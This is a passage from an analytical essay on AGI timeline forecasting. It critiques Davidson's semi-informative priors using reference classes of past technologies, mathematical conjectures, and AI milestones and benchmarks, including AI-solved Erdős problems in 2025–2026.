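| Reading and editing DNA | 1927: as above | 2020: rapid sequencing, synthesis and editing | 93 |
| Solar power | 1881: first panel | 2017: 2.6% of the world's electricity | 136 |
| Steam power | 1712: first commercial engine | 1860: 80% of US power | 148 |

(The supplement has ten entries. Splitting the one on DNA in two gives the 11 examples that Davidson counts, and reproduces his median of 75 years and mean of 78.)

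Some of these durations mostly show how long a technology took to spread, because steam engines, solar panels and computers already worked when the count began. AGI meets Davidson's definition once it exists, even if it isn't widely used. This mismatch is a minor problem, since leaving out steam, solar power, electrification and the internet only lowers the median from 75 years to 69.

A more serious problem is that Davidson chose these end points in hindsight, and few of the people involved were aiming at them. Nobody in 1895 was trying to develop the standard model, the theory that covers every fundamental force except gravity, and the Wright brothers weren't trying to build a jumbo jet. The atomic bomb is the closest example of a field pursuing a stated goal, and it was the quickest of the 11.

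### From 75 years to 1 in 300

With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/*N* gives a median wait of *N* − 1 years, so a median of 75 years corresponds to 1/76. At the end of 2020, that probability would have given a 10% chance of AGI by 2036, and it gives a 6.5% chance for 2027 to 2036. Davidson thinks the list suggests a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50, with 1/50 as the optimistic estimate for someone who thinks AGI resembles the quicker cases.

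Davidson's conservative estimate is 1/300, for several reasons. AGI may be more ambitious than anything on the list. It may take the form of thousands of specialised systems, and covering every human task that way could take more than a century. Fields that explore freely may also do better than fields with a fixed goal, in which case AI research could transform the world without ever producing AGI. Davidson also divides his estimate by three because the list contains only successes.

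If he started from 1/100, that division alone gives 1/300, and the other reasons have no effect. If he started from 1/50, the other reasons lower the figure by a further factor of two. The calculation is loose either way. He also judges the result by its implication that AGI had a 25% chance of arriving within the first century, which feels "roughly right" to him.

The floor of 1/3000 comes from working backwards. Davidson thinks it would be overconfident to give AGI less than a 3% chance within 100 years of sustained effort, or less than 1% within 30. In his framework the chance of success in the first *m* years is

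m/(N + m − 1)

With *N* at 3,000, the chance is 3.2% within 100 years and 1.0% within 30. He adds that the floor should probably be 1/1000, which would give 9% within a century. The 3% is based on a general view that research has a good record and that the human brain proves general intelligence is possible, not on a calculation from the 11 cases. He notes that the brain doesn't prove that a machine can have general intelligence.

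### The projects missing from the list

Someone who judges past builders by the houses still standing will overrate them, because the badly built houses fell down long ago. This mistake is called survivorship bias.

Six of the 11 advances on Davidson's list took longer than 70 years, and two of those six (particle physics and electrification) were complete within the next ten. Taken literally, that gives AGI a one in three chance of arriving by the end of 2036. But Davidson's list includes only projects that were completed, while Fox told Kahneman that 40% of other curriculum teams never finished. If for each of the six slow successes there were two other projects that passed 70 years and were still unfinished at 80, the chance would be 2 in 18, or 11%.

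Projects that are still going, such as fusion power and radical life extension, should count too. A comment on *Report on semi informative priors for AI timelines* adds mind reading and fully immersive virtual reality. Since nobody knows how these will end, it is fair to record each as "not yet", which adds its years of effort to the total without adding a success. Rough start dates of 1951 for fusion, 1968 for virtual reality and 1990 for life extension give 75, 58 and 36 years of effort by the end of 2026. The average yearly success rate is then the number of successes divided by the total years of effort.

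| Cases counted | Successes | Years of effort | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 11 | 11 | 860 | 1/78 |
| Adding fusion, virtual reality and life extension | 11 | 1,029 | 1/94 |
| Adding 30 more unfinished projects as old as fusion | 11 | 3,279 | 1/298 |

Including three unfinished projects lowers the estimated yearly chance of success only modestly. Lowering it to Davidson's 1/300 would require about three unfinished projects for every success, most of them as old as fusion research. That ratio doesn't seem absurd, but it depends heavily on how serious a field has to be to count. The calculation also assumes that every project has the same yearly chance of success, which is surely false.

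Davidson offers two partial defences of his list. The first is that researchers tend to abandon hopeless projects, so decades of sustained work suggest that a goal is promising. The second is that experts regard AGI as feasible. Fusion power has had both sustained work and expert confidence, but it still supplies no electricity grid. Davidson's isolated forecaster also would not have seen any expert surveys. He claims only that these points help "to a small extent", so he still divides by three.

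A better dataset would follow every project from its start, which is possible with new medicines. BIO, a trade association for biotechnology companies, reported in 2021 that successful drugs took an average of 10.5 years to get from phase 1, the first stage of human trials, to approval. Between 2011 and 2020, a drug in phase 1 had a 7.9% chance of being approved. A list of approved drugs would give the 10.5-year average but leave out the roughly 92% of drugs that enter phase 1 and are never approved.

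Correcting for failures at that rate means dividing by nearly 13, whereas Davidson divides by three. But one drug is more like one design for an AI system than like AGI itself. When a candidate antibiotic fails, the search for antibiotics continues, just as AI researchers have dropped many methods since 1956 without giving up the goal. Goals should be reached more often than individual attempts succeed, so dividing by nearly 13 is probably too large a correction for AGI.

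### When does the clock start?

BIO's figure of 10.5 years excludes all laboratory work before human trials. Every duration depends on where one starts counting, and for old ambitions that choice can matter more than anything else. Davidson's reviewers suggested some very old ambitions as an alternative reference class, including immortality, teleportation, soothsaying, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the Moon.

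Powered flight took well over 2,000 years if you start from the Greek myth of Icarus. It took 104 years from 1799, when the English engineer George Cayley sketched a fixed-wing aircraft, and four years from 1899, when the Wright brothers began their work. Depending on the start date, a forecaster could use the same invention to argue for a first-trial probability of 1/2000, 1/100 or 1/5.

To compare how long AGI and another technology have taken, we have to start counting at the same stage for both. Davidson starts AGI in 1956, when a research community formed around it, and the nearest equivalent for flight is probably Cayley or the experimenters who followed him. We could instead start when people first imagined each technology, but AGI would then be thousands of years old too, since the Greeks told stories about Talos, a man made of bronze. Mismatched starting points can make AGI look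 premature, if its 70 years are compared with flight's 2,000, or hopeless, if they are compared with the Wrights' four.

Counting from the start of serious research is the better rule, because wishing for something produces few real attempts at it. But it is hard to tell at the time which research is serious. Alchemists worked for centuries with laboratories, theories and a literature, and never turned one metal into another. Physicists first changed one element into another on purpose in 1919, about two decades after the discovery of radioactivity. They can now make gold from other metals, but only in minute amounts and at enormous cost, so the alchemists' goal of cheap gold is still unmet. A forecaster in 1956 could not have been sure whether AI researchers were more like the physicists or the alchemists.

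One critic, commenting on Epoch AI's explanation of the framework, argued that a first-trial probability is useless because there is no clear first trial. For AGI, the choice of first trial makes little difference within the modern period. Moving the start from 1956 to 1945, the year of the first general-purpose digital computer, lowers Davidson's central 2021 forecast only from 4.2% to 4.1%. The objection is stronger against the comparisons with other technologies, as the example of flight shows.

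### Ten technologies at once

If AGI deserves a decent chance because a scientific field is trying to build it, then other technologies in the same position do too. Davidson therefore checks what his method implies for all of them. He supposes that in 2020 scientists were trying to build ten technologies that would each transform society, and he expects fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive in a ten-year period.

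If that is spread evenly, each technology now has at most a 5% chance per decade, or about 1/200 a year, given the failures it has already had. After *n* failed years, his formula puts the current chance at 1/(*N* + *n*). If the typical field has been failing for 100 years, *N* must be at least 100, so the first-trial probability, 1/*N*, can be no higher than 1/100. If you expect fewer than 0.25 arrivals per decade, the current chance is at most 1/400 and the first-trial probability can be no higher than 1/300.

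Those are the two ceilings in Davidson's report. He gives the number of technologies and the expected arrivals, but not the steps in between, so the 100 years of failure is a reconstruction that happens to fit both ceilings. If the typical field were instead as old as AI was in 2020, the ceilings would be about 1/140 and 1/340. If it were brand new, they would be 1/200 and 1/400.

The ceiling is also very sensitive to the length of the list. If only five of the ten technologies would transform society, each could have a 10% chance per decade, or about 1/100 a year. But after 100 failed years the framework gives less than 1/100 a year whatever the first-trial probability was, so there would be no ceiling.

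Davidson rightly gives very little weight to the precise numbers. The check is more useful against extreme optimism. If ten new fields each started with a first-trial probability of success of 1/10, we should expect about five to succeed within their first decade, and nothing like that has ever happened.

### Two transformations in history

Davidson bases another upper limit on the yearly chance of AGI on how rarely technology has changed work and society as much as many people expect AGI to. If AGI would be such a change, the chance of AGI in a given year can't exceed the chance that any such change begins in that year. He assumes that there have been two such changes, and the natural candidates are the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution* notes that Holden Karnofsky used these revolutions as his standard when he defined transformative AI.

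Two events in the roughly 12,000 years since farming began is a rate of one every 6,000 years, and a first-trial probability of 1/6000 would have implied a 0.3% chance, as of 2021, of AGI by 2036. Davidson instead assumes that the chance in each year is proportional to that year's technological progress, because technology advances far more in a modern year than in an ancient one. This raises the ceiling on the first-trial probability to 1/130.

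His weightings for very early start-times give a rough check on that figure. The period from 5000 BC to 2020 contains as much progress as 203 average years since 1956 if you weight by growth in French income per head, 232 if you weight by population, and 284 if you weight by world economic growth. Dividing two events by those totals gives rates of 1/102, 1/116 and 1/142. Farming began before 5000 BC, so the totals should be somewhat larger and the rates somewhat lower. At 1/130, the chance of AGI arriving by 2036 was 7.7% counting from 2020, and is 4.8% counting from 2027.

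A rate based on two events is very uncertain. If such changes happen at random, two events are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 1/1100 to 1/36 a year (95% range). The count is also debatable. Including electricity and computers would give four events and a ceiling of 1/65 a year. Davidson says there may be no past development with an impact comparable to AGI's, in which case there would be no events to count.

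Nobody founded a research field to start the Industrial Revolution, whereas AI researchers have been trying to build AGI since 1956. The frequency of the two revolutions reflects how often such changes happened when hardly anyone was trying to cause one, so 1/130 is a less secure ceiling than the logic behind it suggests.

### Does a large impact mean a hard problem?

Davidson also thinks a technology's impact is evidence of how hard it is to develop, and he sees this reference class as a way to quantify the common objection that AGI would change the world too much to be realistic.

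Davidson's list of 11 advances offers little support for this. The atomic bomb changed world politics and took 15 years, while solar power took 136 years to reach 2.6% of the world's electricity. But the list can't settle the question, because it includes only major advances, and a fair test would compare them with minor ones. The drug figures weakly support his view, since one successful drug takes about a decade of trials and the main classes of antibiotics took 62 years. But the antibiotics took longer partly because they required developing many individual drugs.

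A better argument for a link is that people look hard for valuable inventions and build the easy ones early, so a valuable invention that is still missing is probably difficult. This argument had little force for AGI in 1956, because general-purpose digital computers were only 11 years old and nobody had had much chance to try. It is stronger after 70 years of work, but the forecast already counts those years as failures, so lowering the first-trial probability because of them would use the same evidence twice.

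## How long do mathematical conjectures stay open?

Mathematical conjectures avoid two problems with Davidson's list of technologies. A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but haven't proved, so it has a clear starting date and, once somebody settles it, a clear end date. Lists of conjectures also include the failures, because mathematicians keep track of famous unanswered questions.

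Davidson relies on a study by AI Impacts, an AI forecasting research group. In 2014 the group collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when they were proposed and resolved (Bergal 2020, *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*). It updated the list in 2020 and used the Kaplan–Meier estimator to estimate the share of conjectures still open after a given number of years.

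### Counting the unsolved cases

The age of an unsolved conjecture is only a lower limit on how long it will take to solve. Leaving out unsolved conjectures would repeat the mistake of studying only successes. Cancer researchers have the same difficulty with patients who are still alive when a study ends. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) gives this as one reason why survival data need special methods.

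The Kaplan–Meier estimator counts each unsolved case until it was last observed, then drops it. The example here uses five conjectures as they stood in 2020. The dates for the three solved ones come from *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024).

| Conjecture | Posed | Position in 2020 | Years observed | Open just before | Estimated share still open |
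|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 1963 | Solved in 1971 | 8 | 5 | 4/5 = 80% |
| Weil | 1949 | Solved in 1973 | 24 | 4 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| P versus NP | 1971 | Open | 49 | – | 60% |
| Burnside | 1902 | Solved in 1962 | 60 | 2 | 60% × 1/2 = 30% |
| Jacobian | 1939 | Open | 81 | – | 30% |

At each solution, you multiply the share still open by the fraction of the remaining conjectures that survived. P versus NP doesn't lower the estimate when it drops out after 49 years, but it leaves only two conjectures under observation, so the solution of Burnside's after 60 years halves the share. In symbols, if *d*ᵢ conjectures fall at time *t*ᵢ and *n*ᵢ were open just before, then

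S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all tᵢ ≤ t

The three solved conjectures had a median wait of 24 years, and all were solved within 60. Including the unsolved ones raises the median to 60 years and leaves 30% still open after that.

### A half-life of 117 years

AI Impacts found that an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits its data closely. Half of the conjectures are still open after 117 years and a quarter after 234. An exponential curve has a constant hazard, which here is

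ln 2/117 = 0.0059, or about 1/170 a year

If AGI had the same yearly chance from the end of 1956, its arrival dates would be as follows.

| Chance that AGI has arrived | Forecast made in 1956 | Forecast made at the end of 2026, with no AGI yet |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1974 | 2044 |
| 25% | 2005 | 2075 |
| 50% | 2073 | 2143 |
| 75% | 2190 | 2260 |
| 90% | 2345 | 2415 |

At this rate, the chance of going seventy years without AGI was 66%. The chance of AGI arriving from 2027 through 2036 is 5.8%, and the chance for 2021 through 2036 was 9.0%.

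Each date in the right-hand column is exactly 70 years later than the date to its left, because a forecaster who is sure of the hazard learns nothing from failure. Davidson instead uses 1/170 as the probability of success on the first trial, which allows for doubt about how hard AGI is. With one virtual success, his framework gives a 4.0% chance that AGI arrives between 2027 and 2036, and the median moves from 2143 to 2265.

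It is slightly surprising that a constant hazard fits at all, because mathematicians should solve the easy conjectures early, and those still open after a century should be harder and be solved at a slower rate. The growing number of mathematicians may have hidden this. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, 60 of them solved and 84 open. They found that the number of new conjectures had grown by about 2% a year, roughly in line with world population, and argued that this growth largely hides the true distribution of waiting times.

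Their best fit was a constant rate of 1% a year, which implies a half-life of 69 years and a 9.5% chance of AGI in the next decade. A log-normal curve fits their data about as well and gives 9.1%. The choice of curve therefore affects the estimate less than the choice between two studies of much the same Wikipedia material.

Hisano and Sornette also put the chance of a solution to P versus NP by 2024 at 41%. An earlier estimate of 50%, published in *New Scientist*, had used only 18 problems, all of them solved. Hisano and Sornette say they allowed for the growing number of mathematicians, but a constant 1% chance per year also gives 41% for the whole period from 1971 to 2024. By 2012 the problem had already been open for 41 of those 53 years, and a constant 1% gives only an 11% chance for the remaining 12. A forecaster who quotes the 1956 column of the table above for AGI today makes the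 same kind of error by counting years that have already passed.

### Good data about a different kind of problem

Davidson considers this reference class the least informative of his four, even though it has the best data, because he doubts that resolving a conjecture is much like developing AGI. A conjecture is one precise statement that a single argument or counterexample can settle, whereas AGI has to perform virtually every cognitive task, and building it takes computers and money as well as ideas. Bergal claims only that the results may help with open theoretical problems in AI, to the extent that those problems resemble mathematics.

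AGI may be more like a large collection of hard problems than a single one. If it required solving ten independent conjectures, each with a half-life of 117 years, the median wait until all ten were solved would be about 456 years. As in the conjunctive model, assuming independence probably makes this estimate too pessimistic, but the result still depends heavily on whether AGI is treated as one conjecture or many.

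### Which way the biases push

AI Impacts had data only on conjectures that people remember, and Bergal lists several ways in which these may be unusual.

People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it. The list would then be missing old conjectures that are still open, which would make the typical wait look too short and AGI too close. Recently solved conjectures may also be easier to remember. Mathematicians pose more conjectures than they used to, so a recently solved conjecture is more likely to be a young one, which would also make waits look too short.

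Choosing famous conjectures has the opposite effect, biasing the data toward long waits, because a conjecture settled within five years rarely becomes well known. Hisano and Sornette found signs that their data were missing many conjectures with waits of a few years to a few decades. Including them would shorten the typical wait and make the forecast for AGI earlier. This correction seems right because AGI was already a prominent goal in 1956.

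The shortage of very old conjectures doesn't bias the estimate, but it makes the far end of the curve unreliable. In the five-conjecture example, the estimate of 30% after 60 years rests on the Jacobian conjecture alone, and it dropped to zero when a counterexample appeared in 2026, after 87 years. AI Impacts' curve also reaches zero at its last point, 750 years, which AI Impacts left out of its fit because its spreadsheet function couldn't handle a zero.

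Nobody has measured how far these biases cancel out. If together they make the rate wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the chance of AGI between 2027 and 2036 could be anywhere from 2.9% to 11%.

### What AI has solved since late 2025

All these waiting times date from when people did nearly all the work. In late 2025 AI began to do more of it, most visibly on the problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a database of these problems. It listed 565 as solved and 652 as open when Quanta Magazine published *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* in 2026.

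In October 2025 Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", since the model had only found existing solutions (The Indian Express, *AI solved an 80-year maths problem*). By February 2026, AI tools had helped mark about 100 problems as solved, but mostly by searching the literature (Scientific American, *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*). Two young enthusiasts thought they had solved one problem with AI at Christmas, but Erdős himself had published a solution in 1977. Such cases reveal another bias in lists of conjectures, since some problems listed as open were solved long ago and their waits therefore look too long.

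Original solutions followed, and mathematicians have checked several of them:

- **Erdős problem 728.** Kevin Barreto and Liam Price obtained a proof from GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026. Barreto confirmed its logic with a separate proof-checking tool, and nobody found an earlier solution.
- **The unit distance conjecture.** In 1946 Erdős proposed a limit on how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. In May an OpenAI model produced a counterexample, which nine mathematicians verified. Hulick (2026), in *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails*, also describes the result as correct.
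- **The Jacobian conjecture.** It concerned when a map built from polynomials can be reversed. In July Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a counterexample that he had found with Claude Fable 5. Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, and Jared Duker Lichtman confirmed it, according to NDTV's *AI Cracks 87-Year-Old Math Mystery That Had Stumped Mathematicians Since 1939*. The two-dimensional version, which dates from 1884, is still open, as SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* points out.

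People sometimes did much of the work too. Ernest Ryu of UCLA spent several days in October 2025 extracting useful steps from ChatGPT's faulty proofs before settling a 42-year-old open question about an optimisation method, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*.

OpenAI's largest claims are less certain. In September it announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, as Mint reported in *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. A company representative said OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI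 publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The manuscripts include claimed solutions to the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science and to the free group factor problem, open since the 1940s. OpenAI supplied computer-checked versions of many proofs, but mathematicians still have to judge their assumptions and significance.

Announced successes also reveal little about how often AI fails. A database of attempts on Erdős problems showed a success rate of 1 to 2% in January, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. In May, Google DeepMind reported solving nine of 353 (2.5%), for a few hundred dollars per problem. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom later gave five AI systems the same 68 open problems and $300 for each, and only GPT-6 Astra solved any, scoring 3%.

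### When the effort changes

The verified results on famous conjectures don't yet prove that the old rate no longer holds. For a list of 84 open conjectures, like Hisano and Sornette's in 2012, a rate of 1/170 per conjecture per year implies about one solution every two years, and their own rate implies a little under one a year. If the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures both belonged on such a list, the chance of at least two solutions in a year would be about 9% at the lower rate and 21% at the higher. Adding Navier–Stokes, Unique Games and the free group factor problem would make five solutions, and the chance of that many in a year is well below 1% at either rate. The case for a sharp break in the rate for famous problems therefore depends heavily on those three claimed solutions, which still need checking.

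The change in effort is much clearer. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took as much computing power as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Many obscure Erdős problems had probably never received that much sustained attention. The rate of 1/170 a year comes from a time when a limited number of mathematicians chose which problems to work on, and far more attempts are now possible each year.

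If every conjecture received ten times as many attempts, each as good as the old ones, the half-life would fall from 117 years to about 12. But repeated attempts by similar models are likely to fail in similar ways, and the easiest problems get solved first. Bloom chose the 68 problems in the later test from those still open in August, based on their interest and difficulty, so the low scores fit a pattern in which AI solves the easier problems quickly and then slows down. Human effort is also changing. Noga Alon of Princeton, who estimates that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped working on them because AI can now solve them.

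For these reasons, neither the historical rate nor the burst of results in 2026 reliably predicts how many conjectures will be resolved over the next ten years. The 5.8% chance of AGI has the same weakness, since it assumes that a year of AI research in the 2030s will achieve as much as an average year of past work on a conjecture. Measuring effort in attempts would be better than counting years, but the AI Impacts data record only when people posed and resolved each conjecture, not how hard anyone tried in between.

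## How long did past AI goals take to reach?

AI researchers have set many smaller goals on the way to AGI, a few of which predate the term "artificial intelligence". These goals resemble AGI more closely than mathematical conjectures do, and most have a public test, although people often disagree about what passing it proves.

### Eight goals and their dates

Work on computer chess goes back to Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 47 years later. For Go, the dates in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) imply a first attempt in 1968 and superhuman play in 2017. According to the notes *insightful ai facts*, speech recognition systems from Microsoft and IBM came close to human accuracy in 2017 on Switchboard, a collection of recorded phone calls.

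In WMT, an annual translation contest, annotators mark the errors in machine translations and in a human translation of the same text. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports that the human version came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024.

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should try to pass for a person in a typed conversation. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes an experiment with nearly 500 participants. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. Interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be the person 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular character.

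No car can yet drive itself everywhere a person can. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By September 2026 it offered them in 14 US cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

| Goal | Start | Finish | Years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | 2019: researchers announce the IMO Grand Challenge | 2025: systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reach gold-medal scores | 6 | The companies' announcements |
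| Champion-level chess | 1950: Shannon's paper | 1997: Deep Blue beats Kasparov | 47 | Shannon; match result |
| Protein structure prediction | 1972: Christian Anfinsen's Nobel lecture | 2020: AlphaFold 2 comes close to laboratory accuracy in the CASP14 contest | 48 | Contest results |
| Top-level Go | 1968: first attempt | 2017: AlphaGo beats Ke Jie, the top-ranked player | 49 | AI Impacts |
| Speech recognition | 1952: a Bell Labs machine recognises spoken digits | 2017: near-human accuracy on Switchboard | 65 | *insightful ai facts* |
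| Machine translation | 1949: Warren Weaver's memorandum | 2024: the best system beats the human version in all three WMT language pairs | 75 | Kim and colleagues |
| Conversation that passes Turing's test | 1950: Turing's paper | 2025: interrogators choose GPT-4.5 over a real person | 75 | UC San Diego |
| Driving without a human | About 1969: an essay by John McCarthy | Open | 57 so far | Compton |

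The median for the seven finished goals is 49 years. Driving has already taken longer than that, so leaving it out makes the typical wait look too short. With eight goals, the median lies halfway between the fourth and fifth shortest waits. The fourth is 49 years, and the fifth will be driving's if it succeeds soon, or the 65 years for speech if it doesn't. The median therefore rises to between 53 and 57 years. (As in the Kaplan–Meier estimator, driving's 57 years serve only as a lower limit.)

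The start date for olympiad mathematics is debatable, and it matters more than this. The six-year figure counts from a challenge that researchers announced when they already had some hope of meeting it. But in 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would prove an important new theorem within ten years. Counting from then gives 67 years instead of six and raises the median for the seven finished goals from 49 to 65 years.

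### What counts as reaching a goal

A lenient judge could count the driving goal as met in 2020, after 51 years, but a strict one would require a car that can drive anywhere a person can. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, and its cars were providing more than 400,000 trips a week by February 2026, according to WLRN's *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets* (2026). But the service still expands district by district. Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026) reported the latest additions in October.

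Translation is harder to judge because the standard has changed. The organisers of the 2025 WMT contest chose difficult texts (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, 2025). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or beat the human translation in ten language pairs. Human translations were still in the top group for six of the 15 pairs that included them, and clearly won for Icelandic, scoring 87.5 out of 100 to 77.6.

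For Maasai, which has few written texts to learn from, the best system scored 9.8 and the human translation 9.6. By a strict standard, this doesn't show that the system matched human translation, because Kocmi and colleagues call its output largely unusable, and the annotators agreed so little that even the human score is hard to interpret. The translation of scientific, financial and legal texts is also far from solved, according to WMT's (2025) description of its separate terminology contest.

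Whether AI has passed Turing's test also depends on the criterion. When GPT-4.5 wasn't given the instructions to play a character, interrogators chose it as the human only 36% of the time, much less often than they chose the real people. But because they were right only 64% of the time, the result still meets Turing's prediction that in about 2000, an average interrogator would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this figure was a forecast, not the pass mark.

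The table below shows how these choices affect the result. As with Davidson's technologies, the yearly rate counts the years spent on goals that are still open. The last column uses that rate as the first-trial probability in Davidson's framework, with one virtual success and 70 failed years.

| Goals still open | Median wait | Yearly rate | AGI from 2027 to 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 years | 1/52 | 7.6% |
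| Driving | 53 to 57 years | 1/60 | 7.2% |
| Driving and translation | 53 to 57 years | 1/71 | 6.7% |
| Driving, translation, speech and conversation | At least 53 years | 1/109 | 5.3% |

Reopening translation doesn't move the median at all, because its 75 years were already well above it. The median changes only when a stricter test reopens a goal that had seemed quick or that helps to fix the middle of the list. In the strictest case, it has no upper limit, since half the goals are open and nobody knows when the next will fall. (Chess is less sensitive. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses a higher bar than one match against a champion, and counts about 49 years from beginner to superhuman play.)

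All four forecasts are well above the 2.6% that Davidson's central estimate gives for the same ten years, and are probably too high. Like Davidson's list of technologies, this one suffers from survivorship bias. It leaves out household robots and the goal, set by RoboCup's organisers in 1997, of beating the human World Cup champions at football by 2050. Dividing the 1/60 rate by three, as Davidson did, lowers the forecast to just under 4%. AGI should also take longer than a typical goal on the list, because it includes most of them.

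### Benchmarks that last for months

AI systems have reached high scores much faster on recent benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing systems. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of it. About 14 months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, the best systems scored a few per cent in March 2025. By September 2026, Astra had reached 95%, according to OpenAI's own figures.

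The year or so that AI now takes to master a benchmark can't be compared directly with the 50 years that older goals took. A benchmark is useful only if it separates good systems from bad ones, so its designers avoid tasks that every system can do and tasks that none will manage for decades. They usually choose tasks near the edge of what systems can already do, so the time AI takes to master a benchmark covers only the last part of a much longer effort.

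How long image recognition took depends on the starting point. AI Impacts (2020) found that computers took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. But they reached the trained level only around 2015, about 49 years after MIT researchers made computer vision a summer project in 1966. Going from untrained to trained human level took longer in some games. AI Impacts gives about 20 years for the video game StarCraft, more than 30 for Go and around 50 for chess.

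Many benchmarks last longer than the famous examples suggest. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text-based benchmarks and found that 29 were highly saturated, meaning that differences between the top five systems were small compared with the uncertainty in their scores. The share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old. If nearly every benchmark fell within a year or two, the share in the older group would be close to 100%.

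These shares can't be converted directly into the time a goal takes, because saturation as defined here doesn't require mastery. A benchmark can be saturated when five systems score equally poorly, and it may remain unsaturated when all of them have passed human level but their scores still differ enough. The sample also excludes little-used benchmarks, since most entries had to appear in at least five reports from major developers. It also dates quickly, as Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI as a benchmark that had remained unsaturated, but OpenAI has since reported 98.5% for Astra on the original version.

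The tasks can also change. The 5% score on FrontierMath was for the original 50 Tier 4 problems and the 97.6% was for a corrected set of 43, so some of the apparent progress could come from removing faulty questions. The translation contest has instead become harder. It used harder texts in 2025 and then added languages such as Ladin and Northern Sámi, as Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task*. Organisers can keep a contest going indefinitely by replacing easy material, even while the systems improve every year.

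A short benchmark lifetime does tell us that systems can improve very quickly once a task is within range. That is real evidence against anyone who expects the final stretch to AGI to take as long as the work before it. What it can't tell us is whether AGI is within range, because nobody picked AGI as a goal on the grounds that systems were close to it. (Indices that combine many tests deal with some of these problems, though they inherit the tests' bias towards work that is easy to score.)

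### The typical goal and the last one

As in Davidson's conjunctive model, AGI arrives only when the last of the necessary abilities does, so the median time to reach a single goal underestimates the time to reach AGI. If AGI needed 100 independent abilities, each would need a 99.3% chance of being in place for there to be an even chance of having them all. That would take far longer than the 50 or so years that a typical goal has taken.

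But the goals in the table were not independent. If we count driving as finished in 2020, seven of the eight were reached between 2017 and 2025, although their starting dates range from 1949 to 2019. If each had an independent 1/52 chance of being reached every year, the chance that all seven would be reached in those nine years would be about 3 in a million. Choosing the list and the period in hindsight exaggerates the coincidence, but can't plausibly explain all of it.

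A common cause probably explains the timing. All seven goals were reached using neural networks trained with large amounts of data and computation, and the systems that succeeded in translation, conversation and olympiad mathematics were large language models. Deep Blue, by contrast, could only play chess. When one method can reach many goals, the last may be reached soon after the typical one. The common cause also means that the waits in the table mostly depend on how early someone proposed each goal. Weaver's memorandum and the IMO Grand Challenge were 70 years apart, but their goals were reached within about a year of each other.

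This weakens the case for multiplying many small probabilities, but it doesn't show that the last ability is near. On the lenient reading, AI had met every goal in the table by the end of 2025, and AGI in Davidson's sense still didn't exist. The missing abilities must therefore be outside the list, or in the parts of these goals that the lenient tests left out. Researchers like goals with a clear score, such as a won match or a correct proof, which also make it easier to train a system. Running a long project or judging whether a client is telling the truth is much harder to score and to train for. The list is therefore likely to overrepresent the abilities that come early.

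How much this delays AGI depends partly on how we read "virtually" in Davidson's definition. If a system could do everything else as well as a person, poor Maasai translation alone would hardly disqualify it. AGI arrives when the exceptions become few and unimportant, which happens before the last goal is reached but could be long after the median one.

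## What does long-run economic growth suggest about timing?

A company with AGI could add workers by buying computers, without waiting for people to grow up and train. Wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries (Hanson, *Economics Of The Singularity*, IEEE Spectrum, 2008), so a cheap substitute for workers could make the whole economy grow far faster. If so, a forecast of when growth will jump is also an indirect forecast of when AGI will arrive, and it can draw on thousands of years of economic history instead of 70 years of AI research.

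The link between the two forecasts may be loose. If nothing except AGI could cause the jump, then

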